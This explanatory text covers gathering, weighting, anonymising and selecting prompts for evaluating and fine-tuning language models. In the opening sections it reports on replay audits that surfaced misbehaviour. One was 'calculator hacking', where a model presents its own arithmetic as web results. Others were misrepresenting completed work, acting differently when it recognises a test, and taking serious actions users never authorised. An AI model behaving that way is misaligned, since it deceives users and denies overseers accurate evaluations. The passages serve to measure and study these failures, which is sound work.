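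The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. When asked about the railcard, for example, it might type the sum into the browser and present the result as something it had looked up. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, which was 21 times too low. In about 200,000 conversations, that means the grader flagged about three replies, while the later rate implies about 70. Bad luck in sampling can't explain a gap that large. This error accounts for most of the replays' shortfall in the average score, but they would still have been slightly behind without it.

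Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit was run afterwards, on replays for that release, but would have found it in time. This is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but those predictions showed no significant advantage over either alternative. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better than it was, and corrected the error. They disclose all of this, but the method would be more convincing if it succeeded on a later release without further changes to the procedure.

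### Changed prompts and an imperfect copy of ChatGPT

A forecast can fail because users' prompts have changed or because the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' prompts:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay rate on new prompts) × (replay rate on new prompts / replay rate on old prompts).

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the source of the prompts are the same, so a difference must come from the environment or chance. In the second, the model and environment are the same, so a difference comes from the prompts. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

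Differences between the replay environment and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the biggest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since replaced it. Web searches and other tools also contribute to the errors, because their results change from day to day.

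This suggests that users' prompts changed only modestly between the two samples, which were six to fifteen weeks apart. The result fits the mild effect of time in LENS, though a small effect on rates of misbehaviour doesn't rule out larger changes in what people ask for.

The researchers sampled prompts from the previous model's whole period of use to cover more kinds of request and smooth out seasonal changes. They later thought the most recent traffic would have been better, because weekly rates for the typical category varied more during one model's period of use than between models. This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods, which could have changed the rates even if users had not changed. A short recent sample is also more affected by seasonal peaks, like the one in tax questions.

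### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, as a substitute. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to these conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

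These results are respectable for prompts that were two to three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that WildChat could reveal even failures that didn't exist when people wrote the prompts. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use. For a failure like this, the model's tendencies seem to matter more than the details of the request.

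Individual forecasts were rough, with 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. If the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to determine whether a model has become slightly safer.

Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agent tasks, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That multiple is hard to interpret, because these six are among the eight misalignment categories, for which the post gives an average error of only 3.6, and no error can be below 1 by this measure. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, and a few extreme misses may have inflated the larger one. Much larger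 errors are still plausible for the six categories, because WildChat's conversations lack the tools that current models use. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, so WildChat would probably predict a coding agent's behaviour even less accurately.

Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0, with a much larger effect on concealed uncertainty.

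Researchers can use public prompts to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked an OpenAI model to flag any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

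Ordinary and adversarial prompts gave nearly the same ranking, even though difficult prompts predicted changes in particular categories poorly. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts. Newer models may also be better on both tests. The judge could have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out such a bias.

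### Recognising tests, and replaying agents' work

Models identify artificial tests as tests far more often than they mistake real conversations for tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of those from traditional tests. The traditional tests often had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

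Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models all did worse in agent safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose moved its results in the opposite direction from telling it a false one. An artificial prompt can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

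Agent tasks are harder to replay than chats. An unreleased model can't safely repeat past tasks on live systems, because it might delete somebody's files. OpenAI instead uses another language model to write the tools' responses. To make these realistic, OpenAI gives that model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge then sees a real continuation and a simulated one and tries to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

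OpenAI now uses replays routinely. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed the same prompts with the old and new models and compared the two simulations, so that errors affecting both would cancel out. Replays of its own staff's coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 would more often take serious actions that users hadn't authorised, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

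OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of its predecessor's. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Other models had produced that traffic, so some of the difference may come from Astra's habits. The simulated tools may also make replays recognisable. Among tasks in which neither model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

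Nearly all the evidence on the method's accuracy comes from OpenAI, the only organisation with the private conversations needed to check it. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

### Prompts that a replay leaves out

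The main study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API. The forecasts may not hold for any of these.

Replaying conversations also can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but would happen about 1,800 times in a week of 18 billion messages.

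More replays would help, but a developer could do better by choosing risky prompts and using importance weights to correct for that choice. A prompt can also get thousands of safe answers before it gets a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt without generating an enormous number of answers.

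Weighting old conversations differently can't add prompts that nobody has sent yet. If a new model can make purchases and the old one couldn't, the old conversations include no requests to buy things and no replies in which the model spends too much. Users may also start giving a more capable model longer or riskier tasks. Williams and colleagues tested their method only on successive GPT-5 models, and they caution that the results don't show how well it would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Someone has to write the first test prompts for a new feature, or have a model write them.

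## Collecting real prompts: sources, consent and who is missing

OpenAI could replay ChatGPT conversations because it already had them and its terms allowed it to use them. A developer without many users has to get prompts from people another way. Every method reaches some people, and some kinds of request, more than others.

### Logs, free chatbots and arenas

A company's own log is usually the closest available match to its deployment distribution, but it leaves out some people, mainly because of the consent terms described below. A random sample of conversations also favours heavy users. Someone who starts ten conversations a day is 70 times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who starts one a week.

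Some companies also collect conversations that users have rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. People probably click these buttons mostly when an answer pleases or annoys them, so rated conversations likely underrepresent ordinary exchanges with adequate answers.

Researchers without a log of user conversations can offer free access to a model in exchange for data, as Zhao and colleagues did for WildChat. Visitors didn't need an account, but before using the chatbot they had to accept an agreement about data collection, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish the conversation. The researchers suspect that links on Reddit brought in too many members of particular forums, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted toxic content. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, which may be why those two countries supplied a quarter of the conversations. Paying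 for everyone's use also limits what researchers can collect. The team closed the GPT-4 version from July to October 2023 because of its cost.

Public arenas also offer free access, but visitors come to compare two anonymous models, so they have a reason to type a riddle or a tricky coding problem instead of an email they need to send. Singh and colleagues found that developers were overrepresented among these visitors.

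### Donated chats and paid writers

Volunteers can also donate conversations they have already had, as users did for ShareGPT. The donor can look through a conversation before deciding to share it, so embarrassing or dull ones are likely to stay private. In other projects, contributors write prompts specially for the dataset, either as volunteers or for pay. Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation tool over several collections:

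| Collection | Where the prompts came from | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People writing for the dataset | 0.00% |
| ShareGPT | Users who chose conversations to share | 0.16% |
| Open Assistant | A crowd of contributors writing for the dataset | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model-comparison site | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Anonymous visitors to a free chatbot | 6.05% |

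The rate of toxic messages in WildChat is almost 40 times the rate in ShareGPT. The two groups of users differ in many ways, so self-censorship can't explain the whole gap. But WildChat's users sent toxic messages at the highest rate even though they had agreed twice that strangers might read what they wrote, so being anonymous seems to have mattered more to them than being recorded.

The way a project recruits people also affects the mix of languages in its data. Spanish makes up 17.6% of the turns in Open Assistant and 2.7% in WildChat. A developer who estimated the demand for Spanish from either dataset could be badly wrong.

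Paid writers can produce prompts to fill specific gaps, such as requests for a feature that no user has tried yet. But they don't actually need the help they are asking for. Like people who write test questions, they are likely to include every fact the model needs.

### Recruited panels

Researchers who recruit a panel choose which people they want to hear from before collecting any conversations. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples designed to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the responses. The researchers linked each conversation to a survey about the participant, so people who use the data can see whose preferences it contains.

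A panel that represents a population doesn't necessarily produce representative prompts. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two about values and two on controversial topics. Two-thirds of the requested conversations were therefore on subjects that make up a small part of ordinary use. The participants were also online workers who could write in English. PRISM is better suited to studying how people disagree about answers than to estimating what they ask.

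Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has a similar purpose. About 3,200 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made almost 200,000 comparisons of model responses. The researchers deliberately made the candidate responses different, because people can't express a preference for a kind of answer that no model offers. Covering five countries is a big improvement on covering one, but people in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia are still missing.

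### Weighting a biased sample

If developers know how a sample is biased, they can correct some of the bias with the importance weights described earlier. Suppose one country supplies 60% of logged prompts but has only 30% of users. Each of its prompts gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and each prompt from elsewhere gets 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

Suppose 20% of that country's prompts are requests for code, compared with 5% of everyone else's. Coding then makes up 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14% of prompts in the raw log, and 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5% after weighting. By Kish's measure, 1,000 weighted prompts give about as precise an estimate as 727 unweighted ones, which is a modest loss of precision.

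Whether 9.5% is the better figure depends on why the country is overrepresented. If a Reddit link happened to attract its users, the weights correct the imbalance. But if its users send 3.5 times as many prompts each as people elsewhere, the raw log already matches deployment, and the weights change the target from the average prompt to the average user. A developer might have good reasons to want that, but it would increase the error on the prompts the model receives if the model got worse for the country's heavy users.

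The calculation also assumes that the people in the log resemble the missing people from the same country. If every logged user from Brazil is a programmer, giving Brazil a higher weight only makes those programmers count for more.

Weighting cannot restore a group that is missing from the data, because there are no prompts to weight. If none of the logged prompts came from Kenya, a developer would in practice merge Kenya with other countries, and prompts from South Africa, for example, would stand in for Kenyan ones. The totals would then look correct, even though the set would contain no Swahili and nothing about Kenyan law.

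Hidden uses cause a subtler problem because the people do appear in the log. Suppose 10% of all prompts are about something embarrassing, such as debt or drinking. People let the company record a fifth of those and four-fifths of everything else. The embarrassing prompts then make up

(0.10 × 0.2) / (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.8) = 2.7%

of the log. Weighting by country, age or sex leaves this figure about where it was if people of every kind hide such prompts equally. The developer could correct it by giving each embarrassing prompt four times the weight of the others, but would need to know the two recording rates, which the log doesn't contain. A survey or an anonymous service might provide a rough estimate. If people record none of these prompts, there is again nothing to weight.

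### What the companies' terms allow

The type of account and the user's settings determine whether a company may train on a conversation. By default, OpenAI may train on chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans (*Data controls in ChatGPT*). Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if the user allows it (*Is my data used for model training?*). Neither company trains on data from its business products unless the customer agrees.

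| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Setting for personal accounts | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default | A model-improvement setting, which new users see when they sign up |
| Private mode, not used for training | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |
| Products excluded by default | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare; the API | Claude for Work, Government and Education; the API |
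| What the company may use even with the setting off | Conversations the user rates; sessions in some programs for sensitive security work | Conversations the user rates; conversations flagged for safety review |

Google's Gemini has a notice saying that people review some saved chats, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

Opting out of training mainly affects how a user's data are used from then on. OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it won't train on new conversations after a user opts out. Anthropic also stops using older stored chats in new training runs, but the user's data stay in finished models and in any run that has already started.

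These terms reasonably protect customers, but they also make the available prompts less representative. The excluded business traffic contains most of the prompts where another company's system prompt precedes the user's message. OpenAI built InstructGPT largely from API customers' prompts, but by default it no longer trains on anything sent through the API. Some personal conversations are incomplete too. Anthropic leaves raw content from connected services such as Google Drive out of its training data. If a user asks Claude to summarise a contract stored there, the training copy may contain the request and the summary but not the contract Claude read.

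The gaps also appear in independent research. All the conversations in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers came from personal plans, and the Claude Code sample came only from people who had let Anthropic use their data.

### Anthropic's change of terms and its later statement

Anthropic used to tell people that it did not train on their chats. In June 2024, it wrote that it had not so far used any customer or user data to train its generative models, and would need explicit permission to do so (quoted in Willison, 2024).

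Anthropic changed its policy in August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to decide whether the company could train on their new or resumed chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. For users who agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years rather than 30 days. The company presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy lets Anthropic train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are partly true, since users had to respond, but anyone who accepted without changing the setting had agreed to training.

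The question came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual pattern around a known enzyme. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his team had already discovered it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, says that Mestre had regularly discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those chats. Anthropic denied this, saying that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biologists couldn't see them, according to a New York Times article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

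If the first part of that statement covers all Claude models and all users, it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's terms. Since 2025, the terms have allowed Anthropic to train on consenting users' chats, and the company warns on its help page that such data will remain in models already trained. Permission doesn't prove that Anthropic has trained on chats, but it would be odd to get permission, keep the data for five years and never use them. The statement could still be accurate if it referred only to the model behind the discovery, or only to Mestre's conversations. The terms would exclude those conversations if Mestre had a business account or had turned off the training setting. For an ordinary user who wants to know what may happen to a chat, the terms are a better guide than the statement.

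Nothing in the terms contradicts the separate denial that the biology team could read the chats. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway. Losing one biologist hardly affects a log, but if people who do unpublished research tend to leave for the same reason, prompts like theirs will become rarer in it.

### Project Lily

Many users may not realise that if they allow training on their chats, people may read them. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Some conversations contained sensitive personal information. A person who worked with the prompts doubted that users would imagine a contractor analysing them.

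The contractors, paid more than $50 an hour, check whether ChatGPT answered the request and whether it was condescending, flattering or full of what the guidelines call "AI-speak", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). They also mark it down for acting human, for example by writing "as a chef, I like to...". One reviewer said that the rules often changed and conflicted, which would make the ratings noisier.

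Reviewers don't see usernames, but Constantin reports that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and roughly where they may live. This makes the review more accurate, because the same reply can suit one user and not another, but it also makes the user easier to identify.

OpenAI responded that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a conversation, but acknowledged that some sensitive details get through. Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. The company pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. The August 2026 version of its page on model training had explained how to opt out but hadn't mentioned human readers. By early December, OpenAI's help page on consumer data stated that authorised staff and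 service providers may access chats to improve OpenAI's models, unless the user has opted out. It also asked people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it, like OpenAI, uses human reviewers. Its privacy page says that it separates chats from the user's ID before any review. The stages of fine-tuning described earlier depend on people who read prompts and judge responses, so the dispute is mainly about whether users knew that people might read their chats.

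European law may require companies to be clearer. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that requires a company to tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. In the United States, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about outside reviewers (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Another proposed class action alleges that the company trained on children's chats without valid consent (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*).

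Publicity of this kind can change the data. If more people turn off training or save their difficult questions for temporary chats, a larger share of the logged prompts will be about recipes and homework.

### Removing identifiers

Removing names and numbers before anyone reads or trains on a conversation can reduce the harm. OpenAI has released a small model for this, called Privacy Filter, and uses a modified version itself. The model labels every token in a text and masks those in eight categories, including people's names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. In OpenAI's example, an email signed by Maya Chen keeps its wording except that placeholders replace her name, phone number and email address.

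The released model found 98% of the identifiers in a standard test, and 94% of what it masked was correct. At that detection rate, it would miss about 20,000 identifiers in a million conversations containing one each. Like the chatbots trained on the filtered data, it can also do much worse on text unlike its training data. On one specialised test, it scored 54% on a measure that combines both kinds of error, and 96% after fine-tuning on a small amount of similar data.

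Masking also makes the data somewhat less useful. In the example email, the filter hides the date of a product launch. A model trained on the masked version would get less practice with dates, though the effect is likely to be small.

A story can identify someone even if it contains none of the eight categories. If a user says they are the only midwife on a small island and describes a mistake during a birth last winter, the neighbours will know who it is. OpenAI warns that the filter "is not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review in sensitive fields such as medicine. That advice is hard to follow if the filter is meant to keep people from reading the text.

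### Synthetic prompts with a privacy guarantee

Developers can go further by replacing real prompts with synthetic ones that have similar statistics. A model that simply imitates real prompts may repeat some of them word for word, so researchers use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

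P( M(D) in S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) in S ) + δ.

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds of an output, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an output has a 1% probability without the midwife's prompt. If ε is 1, her prompt can raise that to at most about 2.7%. If ε is 6, the limit is 403 times 1%, which is over 100%, so it doesn't restrict the increase at all. Actual leakage is often far below the limit, but a large ε guarantees little privacy.

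How well the guarantee protects someone also depends on what counts as one record. If each prompt is a record, someone who has described the same illness in 50 prompts has much weaker protection than someone who mentioned it once.

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) applied this to fine-tuning in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. They were partly concerned about human workers reading users' prompts, two years before the reports on Project Lily. They first fine-tune a language model on real prompts, limiting how much each prompt can change the model and adding random noise to every update. This model then writes a large number of synthetic prompts.

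The synthetic set doesn't match the real one closely, because the noise makes the generator less accurate. In the second step, the researchers sort the synthetic prompts into clusters and count how many real prompts fall nearest to each cluster, again adding noise, this time to the counts. They then resample the synthetic prompts to match those proportions, which is importance weighting with private estimates of the weights. If 8% of the real prompts are nearest to a cluster of complaint letters that makes up 4% of the synthetic set, they select from that cluster at twice the usual rate.

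The resampled prompts seem to be almost as useful for training as real ones. Models trained on them performed comparably to models trained on real prompts, in both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the resampling was crucial to this result.

However, differential privacy does the most damage to rare prompts, and average performance can hide that damage. Suppose the tenants' charity has 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 are about letters and 100 about lock-outs, and it adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each count. The count for letters will usually be between 8,900 and 9,100, which is accurate enough, but the count for lock-outs could be anywhere from 0 to 200. The method can't avoid this entirely, because a request that only one person has made must have almost no effect on the output. Otherwise the output would reveal that somebody made it. A developer who relies on private synthetic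 prompts will therefore need another source for unusual requests.

Later methods need less computation. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024), Xie, Lin and colleagues don't train on the private text. An existing model generates candidate texts, and each private text is matched to the nearest candidate. Noise is added to the number of matches, and the model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest counts. In *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025), Tan, Xu and colleagues privately fine-tune a generator with only 140 million parameters and use noisy topic counts to decide what it should write. The matching method is weak when users do something new, because real prompts can only be matched to candidates that the model has generated.

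### Today's users or everyone affected

A sample of prompts can represent different groups, and choosing which group is partly a value judgment. The simplest choice is the people who use the model now. They receive its answers, their prompts determine its expected error, and a developer can compare the sample with a log of those prompts. Prompts meant to represent anyone else involve guesswork and take up space that could go to requests people are known to make.

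The case against this target is that earlier training partly determines who uses a model now. If a model answers badly in Swahili, Swahili speakers will give up on it or switch to English. The log will then contain few Swahili prompts, as will a training set matched to it, so the next model will probably have the same fault. Future users matter too, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that requests to Copilot changed mainly because of newcomers.

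A model also affects people who never send it anything. A landlord may receive a letter that a tenant wrote with the model's help, and a child in a restaurant photograph may end up on a public website. Neither appears in the logs as a user, so reweighting the logs can't make up for their absence.

People who want prompt datasets to cover non-users as well as users have trouble saying what a representative prompt from a non-user would be. A panel member in a village without reliable internet can invent a question, but it may not resemble what that person would ask after a month of using the model. There is also no natural way to decide how many prompts should come from each country. Sampling in proportion to population would ignore that people in some countries would use the model far more than people in others.

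Developers can resolve part of the disagreement by separating prompts from judgments about responses. The landlord has little stake in how often tenants ask for letters, but does have one in whether the letters are truthful. A developer could take most of its prompts from users and ask a broader group to judge the answers, a task that suits panels such as PRISM. The developer would still have to decide whose judgment counts when tenants and landlords disagree.

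If a training set lacks prompts from a group of users, such as Swahili speakers, a developer could offer them free use of a model for their own work and, with their clear consent, collect their prompts over several months. Their first prompts would probably test whether the model could understand them at all, so the later ones would be more useful.

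## Choosing a training set from a pool of prompts

Developers who have gathered prompts from logs, volunteers and paid writers often have more than they can use, because each prompt for supervised fine-tuning needs a good response and each prompt for reinforcement learning needs many attempts by the model. A team normally removes duplicates first, then decides how much of each kind of prompt to keep, and then chooses individual prompts.

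### Copies, heavy users and test data

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues treated prompts that shared a long opening as duplicates. They kept at most 200 prompts from any one customer, so no customer could supply more than about 0.6% of the 31,000 prompts in the last stage. They also split the data by customer, so nobody with prompts in the training set had any in the validation or test sets.

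Comparing the opening words of prompts takes little compute, and it catches a template such as "Translate this product description into German:" repeated for a thousand different products. It misses templates whose first few words vary. It would also fail on many of today's logs, because two unrelated questions to a bank's assistant both begin with the bank's system prompt. A developer can avoid this by comparing only the users' messages, or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

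Heavy duplication in the training set makes models worse. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on sets of 10,000 examples, including sets that repeated the same 100 examples. Each model's score is the sum of its results on two chat tests, with 0 as the average of all the models compared. Llama 3 8B scored −1.35 with the repeated examples and 1.20 with a random sample from the same pool. Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.43 and 0.87. But Qwen scored −0.49 with 10,000 random examples from Dolly, about the same as with 100 repeated examples from a better source.

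Capping the number of prompts from each user is useful even after a developer has removed duplicates, because people keep their habits of phrasing when they change the subject. Like weighting by country, a cap makes the training set less representative of the average prompt and more representative of the average user. Putting all of a user's prompts in either the training set or the test set makes the test fairer. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well the model serves people whose prompts it was trained on, as probably happened in LENS.

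### Grouping prompts and flattening the groups

To control the mix, a developer first has to sort the prompts into groups, either by clustering their embeddings or by having a language model tag each one. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, used about 6,600 tags to describe users' requests. They picked 6,000 diverse and complex examples, and models trained on these beat open models trained on much larger sets. Because they selected for complexity as well, the result doesn't show how much the variety of tags contributed.

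*Diversity as a Reward* (2025) describes a simple rule that adds an example to the training set only if it has a tag the set lacks. This rule can reject useful combinations of tags. If the set already contains a harmful request in plain chat and a harmless request with tools, the rule would reject a harmful request with tools because it has no new tag, even though only that kind of example distinguishes Rule A from Rule B, the two refusal rules compared earlier. A developer could fix this by checking for new pairs of tags.

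Sampling equally from every group would give a rare kind of prompt as much space as a common one. Flattening is a compromise. The developer raises each group's share to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 70% of prompts ask for writing, 25% for facts and 5% for code. A power of 0.5 means taking the square root of each share, which gives 0.837, 0.5 and 0.224. These add up to 1.56, and dividing each by that total gives about 54% writing, 32% facts and 14% code.

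| | Matching deployment (power 1) | Flattened (power 0.5) | Equal shares (power 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 70% | 54% | 33% |
| Facts | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| Code | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| Simplified error bound, relative to matching | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The last row uses the simplified formula from the statistical theory. Code gets nearly three times as many examples, which cuts its error by 65%, while the error on writing rises by 31%. The average error falls by 19%. With equal shares, the average error does not fall, because writing loses too many examples.

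Flattening also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. If the smallest group is mostly spam, flattening almost triples the amount of spam. The error on prompts held back from the flattened set is also no longer an estimate of the average error in deployment, so the developer needs a separate test set with the original proportions.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested an extreme form of flattening. Their pool was an unfiltered version of the data for Tülu 2, with 5.8 million examples, mostly from FLAN and a similar collection called Open Orca. Llama 2 7B averaged 44.5 over seven tests when they fine-tuned it on 326,000 random examples, and 47.5 when they took equal numbers from each source, as far as each source's size allowed. On the newer Tülu 3 pool, equal sampling made almost no difference to the average (74.7 against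 74.6), because an 11-point gain in coding cancelled out losses in other subjects, including 5 points in mathematics.

Neither pool had the proportions of real use, so these results show that flattening can correct an unbalanced collection, but not whether a developer with a representative log should flatten it.

### Selecting for coverage

Within a group, or across the whole pool, a developer can choose prompts that leave as few gaps as possible. The best-known method, K-center, starts with one or more prompts and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything already chosen. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, write each step as choosing the prompt x that gives

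max over x of ( min over chosen prompts p of distance(x, p) ).

Suppose six prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30. Starting from 0, the method picks 30 and then 11, which gives one prompt from each cluster. But it would still pick the prompt at 30 second if that prompt were a garbled web page. Yang and colleagues removed short examples before selecting, partly because these tended to be low-quality outliers.

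*Rethinking Data Selection* tests a method that is less likely to select outliers. It divides the pool into as many clusters as the training set needs examples, then takes one random example from each. The researchers used it to select from 50,000 Tülu 3 examples, at five sizes from 1% to 25%, and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks. It beat random sampling in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. On HumanEval, models trained on its selections scored 40.2 with 25% of the data, compared with 37.5 for random sampling, but 31.8 with 5%, compared with 36.5.

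The researchers also report that subsets whose cluster proportions were closer to the pool's gave higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Comparing proportions measures how closely a subset matches the pool more than how much of the pool it covers. The correlations also combine subsets of different sizes. A larger subset resembles the pool more closely and gives the model more to learn from, so some correlation would appear even if the choice of examples didn't matter.

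### Selecting for similarity to a target

A developer who knows what users will ask can search the pool for similar prompts. Ivison and colleagues start with tens to hundreds of target examples and run these and the whole pool through a language model. For each text, they average the model's internal representations, giving later words more weight, and then compare the averages. They cycle through the target examples, each time adding the most similar unused pool example to the training set, until the set is full.

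The table shows their results for 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool. The average covers seven tests, including the three shown.

| How they chose the examples | Average | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 44.5 | 33.9 | 18.0 | 81.5 |
| At random, equally from each source | 47.5 | 43.2 | 21.8 | 87.9 |
| By hand (the Tülu 2 mix) | 49.5 | 54.4 | 22.7 | 86.9 |
| Similar to examples of the seven test tasks | 50.9 | 45.6 | 35.2 | 89.0 |
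| Similar to WildChat prompts | 47.8 | 39.3 | 24.8 | 87.3 |
| Similar to Arena Hard prompts | 50.4 | 59.4 | 36.2 | 81.3 |

Training on prompts selected for the test tasks did as well as training on the whole pool, which is about 18 times as large. This is the most favourable case, since the developer knows the tests beforehand. Selecting for WildChat was barely better than equal random sampling on average, and worse on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests. Most of the seven tests are academic, so the average is a poor measure of how well these models would serve WildChat's users, but the AlpacaEval result is disappointing.

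Selecting training data to match a narrow target can hurt a model's performance on other tasks. When Ivison and colleagues selected prompts from the Tülu 3 pool for similarity to Arena Hard, the resulting model had the best AlpacaEval score of those they compared (84.5), but its average score was 67.3, compared with about 75 for random sampling. Its SQuAD score was 66.3, about 20 points below the random samples. Arena Hard contains few tasks like SQuAD's short questions about a passage, so selecting for similarity to it did not favor examples of them.

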